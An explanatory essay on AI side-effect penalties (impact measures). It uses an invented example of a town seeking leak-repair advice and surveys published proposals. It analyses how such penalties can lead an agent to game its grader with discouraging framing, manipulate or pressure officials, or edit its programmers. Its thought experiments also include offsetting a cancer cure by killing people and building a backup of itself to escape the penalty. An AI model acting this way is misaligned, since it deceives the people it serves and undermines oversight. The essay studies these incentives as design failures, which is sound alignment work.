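# Whether a side-effect penalty should count what people do with an AI agent's outputs

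## How a side-effect penalty works and where people enter it

A side-effect penalty, also called an impact measure or impact regularizer, reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. Its purpose is to keep the agent from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase standing on the shortest path across a room. The robot does its damage directly, but many useful agents have little direct effect on the world. If a town asks an AI agent how to cut the leaks in its water pipes, the agent might only write ten pages of advice. The important effects come when the town acts on that advice, as crews dig up streets, the council moves money, and less water runs into the ground. Whoever designs the penalty has to decide whether the digging and the spending count as the agent's impact. Counting them rewards useless answers,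 but if they don't count, the agent can have very large effects through other people without being penalized.

### The formula

The penalty comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, a numerical reward scores the results, and training shifts the program towards whatever scores well. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most published proposals:

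$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d\big(s_t,\; b(s_0, s_{t-1}, t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time step $t$. $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified, which for the town's agent might be a grade for how well the advice would cut leaks. The function $b$ gives the baseline, a comparison world without some or all of the agent's actions. The deviation measure $d$ measures how far the actual world is from the baseline, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is the reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

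Lindner and colleagues argue for penalizing change in general because a designer can usually describe the task but could never finish listing the things to leave alone. People have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can roughly substitute for all the rules nobody wrote down. The assumption that surroundings already suit people fits a vase well but fits leaking pipes badly, since the town asked for advice because it wants the pipes changed.

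The weight $\lambda$ has to separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which writes the weight as $\beta$, compares the vase with an omelette. Walking around the vase takes the robot only a little extra time, so a modest penalty is enough to save the vase. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but the large task reward should outweigh the same penalty.

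Finding a weight that does both is hard. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives an early version of the formula, $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the goal, $R$ the penalty and $\mu$ the weight. A designer could start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer might take a million steps through the range where the AI stays idle, and that the next step might jump over the safe range into the dangerous one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is running. It uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping an error rate under a chosen limit, and obtains guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

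### Choosing the comparison world

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works if the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise it penalizes the agent for changes it had no part in. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt before it reaches the person. In the town, the same baseline would penalize the agent for every newly burst pipe and every repair the crews would have made anyway.

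The inaction baseline replaces the starting state with the world as it would be had the agent done nothing from the start. The agent is then not penalized for sushi that someone would have eaten anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein take "nothing" to mean that the AI was never switched on, and they make that world possible by sending the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also allow a machine that is on and produces an empty string. The two baselines are much the same for a robot in an empty room, but they can differ when people are watching, because a town may respond to receiving a blank page from its new system.

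This baseline has a known fault. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it over the edge. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, which researchers call offsetting.

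Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. It is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at the current step, given everything it has done so far. The agent is then penalized once for each action, when it takes that action, and the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline for later steps. Turner and colleagues write that the baseline aims to allow for the responses of other agents in the environment, "such as humans".

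A comparison that looks only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a vase on the belt. Designers can catch such effects with an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens from a given state if the agent stays idle. They run one rollout from the state after the action and another from the baseline state, then compare the two. The vase breaks only in the first.

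Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing in a simulation that freezes it in mid-air. Written advice mostly avoids this problem, since the agent has finished its part once the town has the text. Almost all of such an agent's penalty comes from the rollout, because one step after the answer, the only difference is some text on a screen. Whether the simulation shows crews in the street depends on how far it runs and whether it includes people who read the text.

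### Turning the difference into a number

Relative reachability, the deviation measure of Krakovna and colleagues, registers what the agent can no longer bring about. Let $\text{Reach}(x;y)$ be a number from 0 to 1 for how readily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, with 0 for impossible. With $s_t$ the current state and $s'_t$ the baseline state, the measure averages the losses over all $N$ states $z$ that the world could be in:

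$$d_{\text{reach}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} \max\big(0,\; \text{Reach}(s'_t; z) - \text{Reach}(s_t; z)\big)$$

Attainable utility, the measure of Turner and colleagues, puts goals in the place of states. The designer picks $M$ auxiliary reward functions, and $V_r(s)$ is the most the agent could earn on function $r$ from state $s$. Gains count as well as losses:

$$d_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{r} \big|V_r(s_t) - V_r(s'_t)\big|$$

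The auxiliary functions need not resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random and report that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in a small grid world.

Their off-switch example shows how much a rollout can change the result. The single auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step the agent stays on, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.996$, as in their experiments, staying on forever is worth 250. The agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at once gives 250. Idling for one step gives 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step, so a one-step comparison measures a change of 1. If the agent stays idle throughout the comparison, it shuts down, and the change is 250. Advice to a town likewise makes a small difference now and a large one later.

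Designers also have to choose which future steps to compare. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future step, while Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted sum over all future steps, so later changes still count, but less.

Both measures count changes to the world, such as new pipes, only so far as they alter what the agent could do or earn. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed measuring the world more directly, through millions or billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, the penalty is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these variables' values. Such a measure could register a town's reaction as plainly as a broken vase, provided that the variables include the town's streets and budget.

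### From an output to a change in the world

The town's ten pages can change the world by three routes. One is the direct footprint, meaning the changes that don't go through a person's decision, such as the agent drawing electricity, storing a file, or turning a valve if someone has connected it to the valves. For an agent that only writes, this footprint is small. Armstrong and Levinstein leave the AI's own power consumption out of their list of variables because it would immediately reveal that the AI was on.

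The answer also has an effect when the town uses it as intended. The crews find the leaks and mend them, which is a large change and the reason anyone built the agent.

The remaining route covers every other change in what people believe or do. For example, a newspaper reports that a machine now advises the waterworks, the next town copies the plan without checking its own pipes, or an engineer who disagreed stops objecting. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith call some of these changes epistemic side effects, meaning unintended changes in what some agent knows or believes. One occurs when a household robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards and the owner can no longer find the cups. The harm is the owner's loss of knowledge, since the physical change is trivial. Their conference paper, *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), extends an existing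 method to avoid some of these effects in certain cases, but leaves the general problem open.

Armstrong and Levinstein observe that, whatever the answer contains, people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done anything, and that this alone could influence economic policy or the later development of AI. They argue that if the penalty included all these effects, there might be no safe setting of its weight, so that the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact.

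A human reaction here means anything people do or refrain from doing because of the agent's output, including both the requested repairs and the unrequested newspaper story. The formula has no separate symbol for human reactions. Whether a reaction adds to the penalty depends on how people behave in the baseline.

### What it means to count a reaction

Write $W(o, h)$ for the course the world takes when the agent gives output $o$ and people behave in manner $h$. Let $h(o)$ be how people behave once they have seen $o$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for silence. The actual world is $W(o, h(o))$. A penalty that counts human reactions measures

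$$d\big(W(o, h(o)),\; W(\varnothing, h(\varnothing))\big)$$

In the comparison world the agent is silent and people respond to the silence. The repairs appear on one side only, so they add to the deviation. A penalty that does not count human reactions measures

$$d\big(W(o, h(o)),\; W(\varnothing, h(o))\big)$$

Now the agent is silent in the comparison world, but people still behave as if they had seen its output. The crews dig in both worlds, so the digging cancels and only the agent's direct effects remain. Whether the penalty counts people's responses therefore depends on whether the baseline uses $h(\varnothing)$ or $h(o)$.

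Two published proposals leave people's reactions to an AI's outputs out of the penalty. The blog post *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* describes a comparison in which the machine does nothing but the human acts as though it had carried out its plan. Armstrong and Levinstein reach a similar result with probabilities. They add a back-up system that emits random messages whenever the AI is off, so that any given message could occur with or without the AI. They then compare only worlds that contain the same message. This leaves reactions to the message out of the penalty, but Armstrong and Levinstein say that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

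Each comparison world has its own difficulty. Using $h(\varnothing)$ requires predicting what people would do if the AI said nothing. A commenter on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* thought they would be more likely to conclude that the design had failed and try another variant than to give up. Armstrong and Levinstein make a similar point about an AI that fails to start, which its owners will probably just try to turn on again. The prediction affects the size of the penalty. If the town would have hired a consultant and made the same repairs anyway, the repairs hardly count as a deviation, even under a penalty that counts everything.

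Using $h(o)$ can make the comparison incoherent. In an example from the same post, a machine pushes a vase to the left, bringing it within reach of a person, who decides to break it. If the push is removed but the person's behaviour is kept the same, the vase survives. The comparison then attributes the breakage to the machine, even though it was meant to leave the person's decision out. Advice raises a milder version of the problem, because the crews in the comparison world must drive to exactly the right street in response to a report nobody wrote. One can stipulate such a world, and the stipulation is clear enough to work with for a single written answer.

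### The running example

The figures below are invented. They describe five outputs the agent might give the town, with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Output (invented figures) | Task reward | Direct footprint | Size of human reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Weak answer | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Full answer framed so that few people act | 10 | 1 | 1 |
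| Answer that gets the town to rebuild its whole network | 15 | 1 | 100 |

The full answer tells the town how to find its hidden leaks and which to mend first. The weak answer covers only the leaks already visible at the surface. The framed answer has the same content as the full one, but it opens with so much about cost and doubt that most readers put it away. It still earns 10 points, because the reward in the first four rows depends only on the text. In the last row, 5 of the 15 points come from what people do after reading.

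The human reaction is the difference between what people do with the output and what they do with a blank page, assuming that a town with a blank page carries on as before. The deviation is the direct footprint plus whatever part of the human reaction the designer counts, and each unit of deviation reduces the agent's reward by half a point. Real deviation measures would not yield such tidy units, and the units would not simply add up.

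## What happens when every human reaction is counted

If the penalty counts everything people do because of the agent's output, the agent's score is its task reward minus λ times the sum of the direct footprint and the human reaction. The full answer has a task reward of 10, a footprint of 1 and a reaction of 20. At λ = 0.5, the penalty is 10.5 and the score is −0.5, so the agent would score higher by submitting a blank page.

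| Output (invented figures) | Task reward | Counted deviation | Penalty at λ = 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer | 10 | 21 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| Weak answer | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Full answer framed so that few people act | 10 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Answer that gets the town to rebuild its whole network | 15 | 101 | 50.5 | −35.5 |

Counting reactions ranks the rebuilding answer last by a wide margin, but it also ranks the full answer, which the town asked for, fourth out of five. The full answer ranks low partly because λ is too high for this task, which the designer can correct. The rest of the problem comes from the framed answer (the discouraging answer, for short), and no choice of λ corrects it.

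### Choosing the weight

Suppose for now that the agent cannot produce the discouraging answer. The weak answer is then the best of the remaining four, with 2 points, even though it leaves out the hidden leaks.

A lower weight fixes this, provided it isn't too low. The full answer scores 10 − 21λ and the weak answer 4 − 4λ, so the full answer scores higher when λ is below about 0.353. Rebuilding scores 15 − 101λ, which is higher than the full answer's score when λ is below 0.0625. Between those two values, the full answer scores highest. At λ = 0.25, for example, it scores 4.75, against 3 for the weak answer, 0 for the blank page and −10.25 for rebuilding.

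A real designer would not have the table and could skip this window while lowering λ, as Armstrong and Levinstein warned. In the town, a designer who starts at 1.2 and goes down by 0.4 at a time would get a blank page, then the weak answer twice, and then a rebuilt network. With smaller steps, the designer would have found the full answer.

### The answer that nobody acts on

Once the discouraging answer is available again, tuning λ no longer helps, because no value makes the full answer score highest. The discouraging answer earns the same 10 points as the full answer but provokes a reaction of 1 instead of 20, so it is ahead by 19λ. Raising λ widens the gap, and lowering it to zero only produces a tie, with rebuilding ahead of both. A designer who starts with a very high λ and lowers it will get a blank page until λ reaches 5, then the discouraging answer until λ reaches about 0.05, and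 then rebuilding.

The discouraging answer is also harder to catch than the weak one. An engineer who reads the weak answer may notice that the hidden leaks are missing. The discouraging answer lists all of them, so a grader who marks only the text has no reason to mark it down. This failure can happen even if the agent doesn't set out to mislead anyone. If the tone of the opening pages affects how many people act, and the grade doesn't depend on tone, training will favour whatever tone leads the fewest readers to act.

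### Rewarding the agent when people act

The obvious repair is to grade what the town does as well as what the agent writes. Let the discouraging answer lose $x$ points because the leaks stay unmended. The full answer then beats it if

$$10 - 21\lambda > 10 - x - 2\lambda, \quad\text{which means}\quad x > 19\lambda.$$

At λ = 0.5, the discouraging answer would have to lose more than 9.5 of its 10 points for the full answer to outscore it, and the full answer would still score below a blank page. At λ = 0.25, a loss of more than 4.75 points is enough. A designer could produce that loss by giving half the marks for the text and half for mended leaks. The discouraging answer would then score 4.5 and the full answer 4.75, so the change works in this example, though narrowly.

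The trouble is what else such a reward encourages. Let $p$ be the probability that the town acts on the answer, with a reaction of 20 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The agent's expected score is

$$10 - x - 2\lambda + p\,(x - 19\lambda).$$

This rises with $p$ exactly when $x$ is greater than 19λ. So any $x$ that makes the full answer score higher than the discouraging one also rewards the agent for raising the chance that the town acts, whether by informing the council or by pressing it. A clearer map of the leaks would raise that chance, but so would an exaggerated estimate of next year's repair bill or a hint that voters will blame the mayor. If $x$ is below 19λ, the agent gains by making action less likely.

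A reward proportional to the amount people do works even less well. If each unit of human reaction gives the agent $k$ points, the full answer scores higher than the discouraging one only when $k$ is greater than λ. But then every further unit of activity raises the agent's score, so rebuilding scores higher than the full answer. The designer would have to reward only the wanted repairs, and a designer who could specify those could also consider exempting them from the penalty.

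### Pink cars and cancer cures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes more extreme versions of these failures in *Low impact*, an article on Arbital, an online reference site about AI alignment. He considers a penalty with an inaction baseline that counts every human reaction, because the outcomes it compares include what people do.

In one example, people ask an AI to paint all cars pink. People will notice the colour, and whoever gave the instruction presumably wants them to. But their noticing, and whatever they do about it, adds to the distance, so the AI has a reason to obscure their vision. As with the discouraging answer, the AI would complete the task and then prevent the reaction that the task was meant to produce.

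In Yudkowsky's cancer example, a cure lowers the annual number of deaths, which moves the world away from the one in which the AI did nothing. The AI can move it back by killing as many people as the cure has saved. This is offsetting, like putting the rescued vase back on the belt, except that the agent cancels a benefit by adding a separate harm. The same penalty would also count other ordinary consequences of a cure, and Arbital lists some, such as patients noticing that they are well, hospitals losing income, and the population growing.

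An AI penalized for every human reaction could edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done had it stayed idle, which would make the measured reaction zero. Less drastically, an AI that receives a series of tasks has a reason to influence its programmers to choose tasks with less impact. For example, an agent that advised the town every year could lower its penalties by steering the council towards questions whose answers change very little.

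These are thought experiments, and most of them assume powers that an agent writing ten pages on pipes would not have. But the incentive works in the same direction in the town's case. The penalty shrinks as people behave more as they would have if the agent had said nothing, regardless of what makes them behave that way. Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that carries out one step in a larger plan to protect the Earth from disaster. If the penalty counts preventing the disaster as an impact, the AI has a reason to carry out its step in the way least likely to work. A text-only agent can do the same through its choice of wording.

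### Clinginess

An agent is clingy if it tends to stop other people from having effects, because those effects would add to its own penalty. The term comes from *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 blog post by Alexander Turner, who writes as TurnTrout and is the first author of *Conservative Agency*. The post proposes a penalty called whitelisting, in which the designer shows the agent examples of acceptable changes to objects. The penalty then applies to any other change in what the agent believes the objects around it are, such as a vase turning into shards.

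TurnTrout tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelisting agent reached its goal in all of them without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. This is good evidence that the penalty restrains the agent's own movements, but the experiment measured broken vases, not how the agent treats people. The penalty applies no matter who breaks the vase, so the agent has a reason to stop a child who is about to knock it over.

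Turner adds that the easiest way for the agent to avoid penalties may be to put the relevant objects into some kind of protected stasis and pursue its goal around them. He thinks this might not be a problem if the designer has specified the goal nearly right and scaled the penalty properly. In the town, the equivalent would be getting the council to forbid anyone to touch the pipes.

The inaction baseline removes part of this incentive, since the agent isn't penalized for repairs that the crews would have made anyway. But the agent still has a reason to interfere with anything they do differently because of its answer.

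Turner uses the example of a small forest fire in California to show how hard it is to define the boundary of such effects, and asks at what point a person could truly say they had not started it. The person might light it in plain view, deliberately persuade somebody else to light it, or incite somebody unintentionally but predictably. They might also set off a moderately complex chain of events that ends in somebody deciding to light it, or do something as slight as the beat of a butterfly's wings that has the same result. The arsonist might or might not have already been inclined to start a fire.

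Turner argues that, taken literally, these cases don't differ in responsibility, because the fire happens if and only if the person acts. He suspects that people feel a difference because they can't foresee where their actions lead. Someone who knew everything and still acted could blame nobody else. He calls the problem "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures", including his own.

The argument assumes that responsibility depends on what would have happened otherwise. Many people would reject this for the middle cases because the arsonist made a choice. Turner says in a note that responsibility is an important part of moral theory and worth preserving, and he later proposed a method for separating the agent's effects from other people's. But a penalty that counts every reaction does not make this distinction. If the council studies the ten pages and decides to mend its pipes, the agent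 receives the same penalty as if it had tricked the council into making the same repairs.

Turner's argument also has an awkward consequence for capable agents. If distant effects count because the agent can foresee them, an agent that sees further ahead is penalized for more of them. It can foresee its answer leading to the newspaper story, the council vote and the neighbouring town copying the plan, so it has a reason to take precautions against all of them.

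### Whether stopping people is itself a large effect

Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability paper, questioned this reasoning in an online exchange with Turner. She doubted that penalizing an agent for human reactions would necessarily lead it to put people in stasis, because stasis would itself be a large effect. The penalty might instead teach the agent to avoid undue influence on people, which she thought would be good.

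Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset.

The example supports Krakovna's view of outright stasis. Suppose a sixth output contains the full answer and also gets the council to stop all work on the network. Crews who would have spent the year repairing burst mains and broken meters stay at home. If that routine work comes to 40 units, another invented figure, the counted deviation is 41 and the agent scores −10.5. The score is low because the routine work continues in the comparison world. The rebuilding answer supports her hope about influence, since persuading the town to take on an enormous project brings the largest penalty in the table.

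Her objection doesn't apply to the discouraging answer. With that answer, the crews still mend burst mains, and only the additional repairs don't happen. Those repairs don't happen in the comparison world either, so nothing appears to be missing. The discouraging answer also influences its readers, through selective emphasis, but it leads them back to what they would have done anyway. The penalty measures how far people's behaviour moves from the baseline, and this kind of influence reduces that distance.

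To penalize the discouraging answer, the designer would need another point of reference, such as what people would do after a plain version of the full answer. Suppose the agent receives an additional penalty of μ for every unit by which the human reaction falls short of 20. The discouraging answer falls short by 19 units, so the full answer scores better whenever μ is greater than λ. But if the council reads a plain and honest answer and turns it down for reasons of its own, the agent is penalized for the shortfall and can reduce the penalty by pressing the council to change its mind. This is the kind of offsetting incentive Turner expected, in which the agent gains by pushing people back towards a reference course. The designer would also need to know, before the agent had said anything, how the town ought to respond.

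In the same exchange, Turner considered a penalty on any step-by-step departure from the course the world would have taken without the agent. He thought it might avoid both manipulation and stasis, but saw it as another kind of clinginess because it ties the agent to one particular history. Krakovna expected the penalty to keep the agent from being useful or finding unforeseen solutions on complex tasks, where the designer doesn't know in advance which actions are wanted. She also saw that it would still produce offsetting. If an agent deflects an asteroid that would otherwise have killed everyone, everything people do afterwards departs from a history with no people in it, so the agent has a reason to undo the rescue.

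Turner considered uselessness a fairly harmless fault as long as the agent could ask people to approve particular changes. He worried more that an intelligent agent would pursue its goal hard while avoiding the penalty on technicalities. The discouraging answer has both problems, because it gets full marks and almost no penalty while the town's pipes keep leaking.

### What people do after a blank page

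All the scores so far rest on the assumption that a town given a blank page would carry on as before. Turner thought the odds of people not reacting to an AI that produced nothing were "pretty slim", since its owners would probably try another design.

The choice of assumption can reverse the ranking. Suppose that after a blank page the town buys a second system, which gives the full answer, and the crews mend the hidden leaks. The comparison world then contains 20 units of repairs. The right-hand column assumes that the repairs under the different answers overlap as much as possible.

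| Output (λ = 0.5) | Score if a silent agent leaves the town as it was | Score if the town turns to a second system |
|---|---|---|
| Blank output | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer | −0.5 | 9.5 |
| Weak answer | 2 | −5 |
| Discouraging answer | 9 | 0 |
| Rebuilding answer | −35.5 | −25.5 |

With a second system waiting, the full answer scores much better, because the repairs would have happened anyway. The discouraging answer loses its advantage, since it now prevents 19 units of work that would have been done if the agent had stayed silent. The agent's outputs and people's responses to them are the same in both columns, and only the prediction of what would happen if the agent stayed silent has changed.

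But the prediction can also let large effects go unpenalized. If the second system would have talked the town into rebuilding everything, the first agent is penalized only for its direct footprint when it does the same. Rebuilding then has the highest score, 14.5. Arbital describes a similar problem, which it credits to Stuart Armstrong, in which two AIs share a task and each will take over all of it if the other fails. Each therefore calculates that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so both report a tiny impact even though their combined impact is very large. An agent might also build a backup of itself first, so that its later actions count as things that would have happened without it.

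Turner noticed that the second system may also have a penalty of this kind and may predict what would happen if it, too, stayed silent. Its silence might lead to a third system, which would make the same kind of prediction. He asked where this would end and guessed that people would eventually try a completely different kind of agent. The first agent's penalty would then depend on a forecast about a machine that nobody has designed.

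### Why better prediction makes silence more attractive

Even once the designer has settled on a forecast of what happens if the agent says nothing, the penalty is harder to use when small actions have large and scattered consequences. In a chaotic environment, almost any action makes the world very different from how it would otherwise have been, so the agent receives a large penalty whatever it does. It therefore stays idle unless the designer makes λ small, a problem Lindner and colleagues call an inaction incentive. But a small λ may be too weak to prevent real damage.

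They distinguish between typical actions, which an agent needs for a wide variety of tasks, and atypical ones. A robot can still do most jobs if it is heavily penalized for firing a weapon, but it can't do any if it is heavily penalized for moving. Their examples concern weather and machinery. The distinction doesn't help an agent that gives advice, because telling people things is its typical action.

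In the town example, counting every human reaction can eliminate the usable range of weights. Suppose the discouraging answer is again left out, and any answer, good or bad, sets off $C$ additional units of scattered human activity, such as arguments in the council, newspaper columns, and a changed vote at the next election. The blank page sets off none. The full answer then beats the blank page only if λ is below $10/(21 + C)$, and still beats rebuilding only if λ is above 0.0625. With $C = 40$, the upper limit on λ falls from 0.353 to about 0.164. The two limits meet when $C$ reaches 139. Beyond that, no weight selects the full answer, and as the designer lowers λ, the agent switches directly from leaving the page blank to rebuilding the network.

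An agent that predicts better will find more of this scattered activity. Lindner and colleagues expect the inaction incentive to become more apparent in agents that can foresee the detailed consequences of their actions. They don't think keeping the agent ignorant would solve the problem, because it needs those predictions to avoid side effects. If a designer set λ = 0.25 while the agent foresaw only the crews' work, the agent would give the full answer, which would score 4.75 points. If a better model of the town then added 40 units to the forecast, the full answer would score −5.25 and the agent would say nothing, although neither its advice nor the town had changed.

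One response is to measure the world more coarsely, as Armstrong and Levinstein recommend. The designer might record the town's total water loss instead of the route of every repair van. Lindner and colleagues object that chaotic dynamics can also show up in coarse quantities, and that an advanced system might change how it represents the world, so the designer would no longer choose which quantities are measured. Coarse measurement has another drawback in the town, because the advice is supposed to change water loss.

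Lindner and colleagues see the deviation measure as the core of the problem. It usually doesn't matter if a robot's movements alter the weather, but it matters very much if they cause a hurricane, and a measure of size alone may not distinguish the two. For a town, the measure would have to distinguish a lively council debate from a ruinous building project, which requires some view of which human reactions are harmful.

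Arbital describes the opposite danger for measures that have a ceiling. If every action pushes the measure to its maximum, the penalty is the same for all of them and no longer affects the agent's choice. This problem could appear late. During training, the agent might have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty would seem to work. It would stop working once the agent had a more detailed model in which every action affects everything. In the town, if every answer reached a ceiling of 100 units, the blank page would remain the best output while λ is above 0.15. Below that, the agent would choose rebuilding, which earns the most and would no longer have a larger penalty than the other answers.

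## What happens when human reactions are not counted

A designer can remove the agent's reason for discouraging people by leaving their reactions out of the penalty and counting only the agent's direct effects. These are easy to define when the agent writes one report and the town does everything else. It gets harder when the agent and the people around it take turns responding to each other, because the designer needs a rule for deciding who caused which effects. Turner proposed such a rule in his 2018 post *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, and found that it prevents clinginess but creates the opposite failure.

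### Separating the machine's effects from the person's

Turner describes a game between a human, H, and a machine, M. H can also stand for everyone other than the machine. Each player follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation, and can always choose to do nothing. The set $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ contains everything that happens, immediately or later, because the players follow their policies $\pi_H$ and $\pi_M$. The problem is to find which of these effects the machine is responsible for.

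He starts with a game that lasts one turn. The machine faces two buttons, one of which razes a city for 0.001 units of utility, while the other is labelled "Don't". Here the ordinary comparison with inaction is enough:

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H, \varnothing)$$

The subtraction leaves only the effects that occur if the machine acts but not if it does nothing. The person has no time to respond within a single turn, so the machine alone causes these effects.

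Over several turns the person can respond. Suppose M presses a button and H, having seen this, presses a different one. H would not have done so otherwise, so the comparison with inaction adds the effects of H's button to M's penalty. Turner objects that this ignores H's right to change its mind. In his next version, M does nothing in the comparison world, but H acts as if M had carried out its policy:

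$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H \mid \pi_M,\; \varnothing)$$

The term $\pi_H \mid \pi_M$ stands for what H would do after watching M follow its policy. H now presses the button in both worlds, so the effects of pressing it cancel out.

This works as long as M's actions never change what H can do. It fails in Turner's example, where M pushes a vase within H's reach and H decides to break it. The vase survives in the comparison world, so the rule adds the breakage to M's penalty.

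Turner's solution is to go through the machine's plan one step at a time. For each step $t$, the designer runs two simulations. M follows its plan up to and including step $t$ in one of them, and stops a step earlier in the other. H does the same things up to step $t$ in both, and then stops too. Writing $\pi^{:t}$ for a policy that a player follows for $t$ steps before going idle, the effects that count at step $t$ are

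$$\text{effects}(\pi_H^{:t}, \pi_M^{:t}) - \text{effects}(\pi_H^{:t}, \pi_M^{:t-1})$$

Suppose M pushes the vase at step 1 and H breaks it at step 2. The simulations for step 1 differ only in the push, since H goes idle before it can break anything. In both simulations for step 2, M has already pushed the vase and H breaks it. The breakage never occurs in only one of the two simulations being compared, so it doesn't add to M's penalty.

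The rule can still penalize M for a breakage that never happens. Suppose M pushes a vase off a table, certain that it can catch it, and then does. The vase is unharmed, but it breaks in the simulation in which M goes idle after the push, so the rule penalizes M. Turner corrects this by counting an effect only if it also occurs, at the same time step, when M carries out its whole plan.

Krakovna asked about delayed effects, such as when a machine puts a vase on a conveyor belt that later breaks it. Turner replied that both simulations keep running after the players stop, so the broken vase appears in one of them and counts exactly once. The table shows how each version of the rule treats the four cases.

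| Case | Comparison with inaction | H acts as if M had acted | Step by step | Step by step, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H presses a button in response to M | Adds to M's penalty | Does not | Does not | Does not |
| M pushes a vase within reach and H breaks it | Adds to M's penalty | Adds to M's penalty | Does not | Does not |
| M pushes a vase off a table and catches it | Does not | Does not | Adds to M's penalty | Does not |
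| M puts a vase on a belt, which breaks it | Adds to M's penalty | Adds to M's penalty | Adds to M's penalty | Adds to M's penalty |

The corrected rule gives the answer Turner wants in every row. It also takes fairly little computation for what it does, because the number of simulations grows with the number of steps in the plan, not the number of people.

It also avoids two problems with counting everything. First, the designer no longer has to forecast what people would have done if the machine had stayed silent from the beginning, such as whether the town would have bought a second system, because each comparison removes only one action from what has happened so far. Second, it is harder for the machine to avoid a penalty for damage that would have happened anyway. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, the machine escapes a penalty for causing similar destruction only if it affects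 the same objects, in the same way, at the same time step.

### What the rule assumes

Turner lists several demanding assumptions, one of which is that the designer can identify every relevant agent. In the town, these would include the council and the repair crews, but also the newspaper's editor and the engineers in the next town. If the designer leaves out the editor, the simulations treat the editor as part of the environment, and the newspaper story counts as the machine's effect. Turner thinks this assumption would be hard to meet reliably and says he doesn't see a way around it.

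The machine also has to predict perfectly both the other agents and the results of its own actions. Turner suggests that a powerful but imperfect model might be enough, perhaps by comparing how likely a side effect is with and without the action, but he leaves this for later work. The machine must also reason sensibly about actions that nobody will take. This is hard for a machine that runs a fixed program, because a world in which it acts differently may be logically impossible.

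Finally, he assumes a good way to divide the world into objects and list the side effects on them. He later sketches a version without a discrete list, in which the machine represents the world by continuous quantities and the rule picks out which changes in those quantities are the machine's own.

No real designer could satisfy all this, but Turner was asking what an ideal rule would do before considering how to compute it. That makes the failure he found more serious, because it occurs even if the machine predicts everything correctly and the designer has missed nobody.

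### From clinginess to scapegoating

An agent with this penalty has no reason to be clingy. If people break vases or dig up streets after reading its advice, its penalty stays the same, so it gains nothing by stopping them. In the town example, exempting human reactions leaves only the direct footprint in the deviation, and that is 1 for every written answer.

| Output (invented figures, λ = 0.5) | Task reward | Counted deviation | Score with reactions exempt | Score with every reaction counted |
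|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Weak answer | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Discouraging answer | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Rebuilding answer | 15 | 1 | 14.5 | −35.5 |

The full answer now scores far higher than the blank page and the weak answer. It also ties with the discouraging answer, so the agent no longer gains by discouraging readers. But the rebuilding answer, which used to score lowest by a wide margin, now scores highest.

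Changing λ can't fix this. Every written answer has the same footprint, so raising λ lowers all their scores equally. The rebuilding answer stays ahead until λ reaches 15, and beyond that the agent submits a blank page. When every reaction counted, values of λ between 0.0625 and about 0.476 put the full answer above both the blank page and rebuilding, but no value does so when reactions are exempt.

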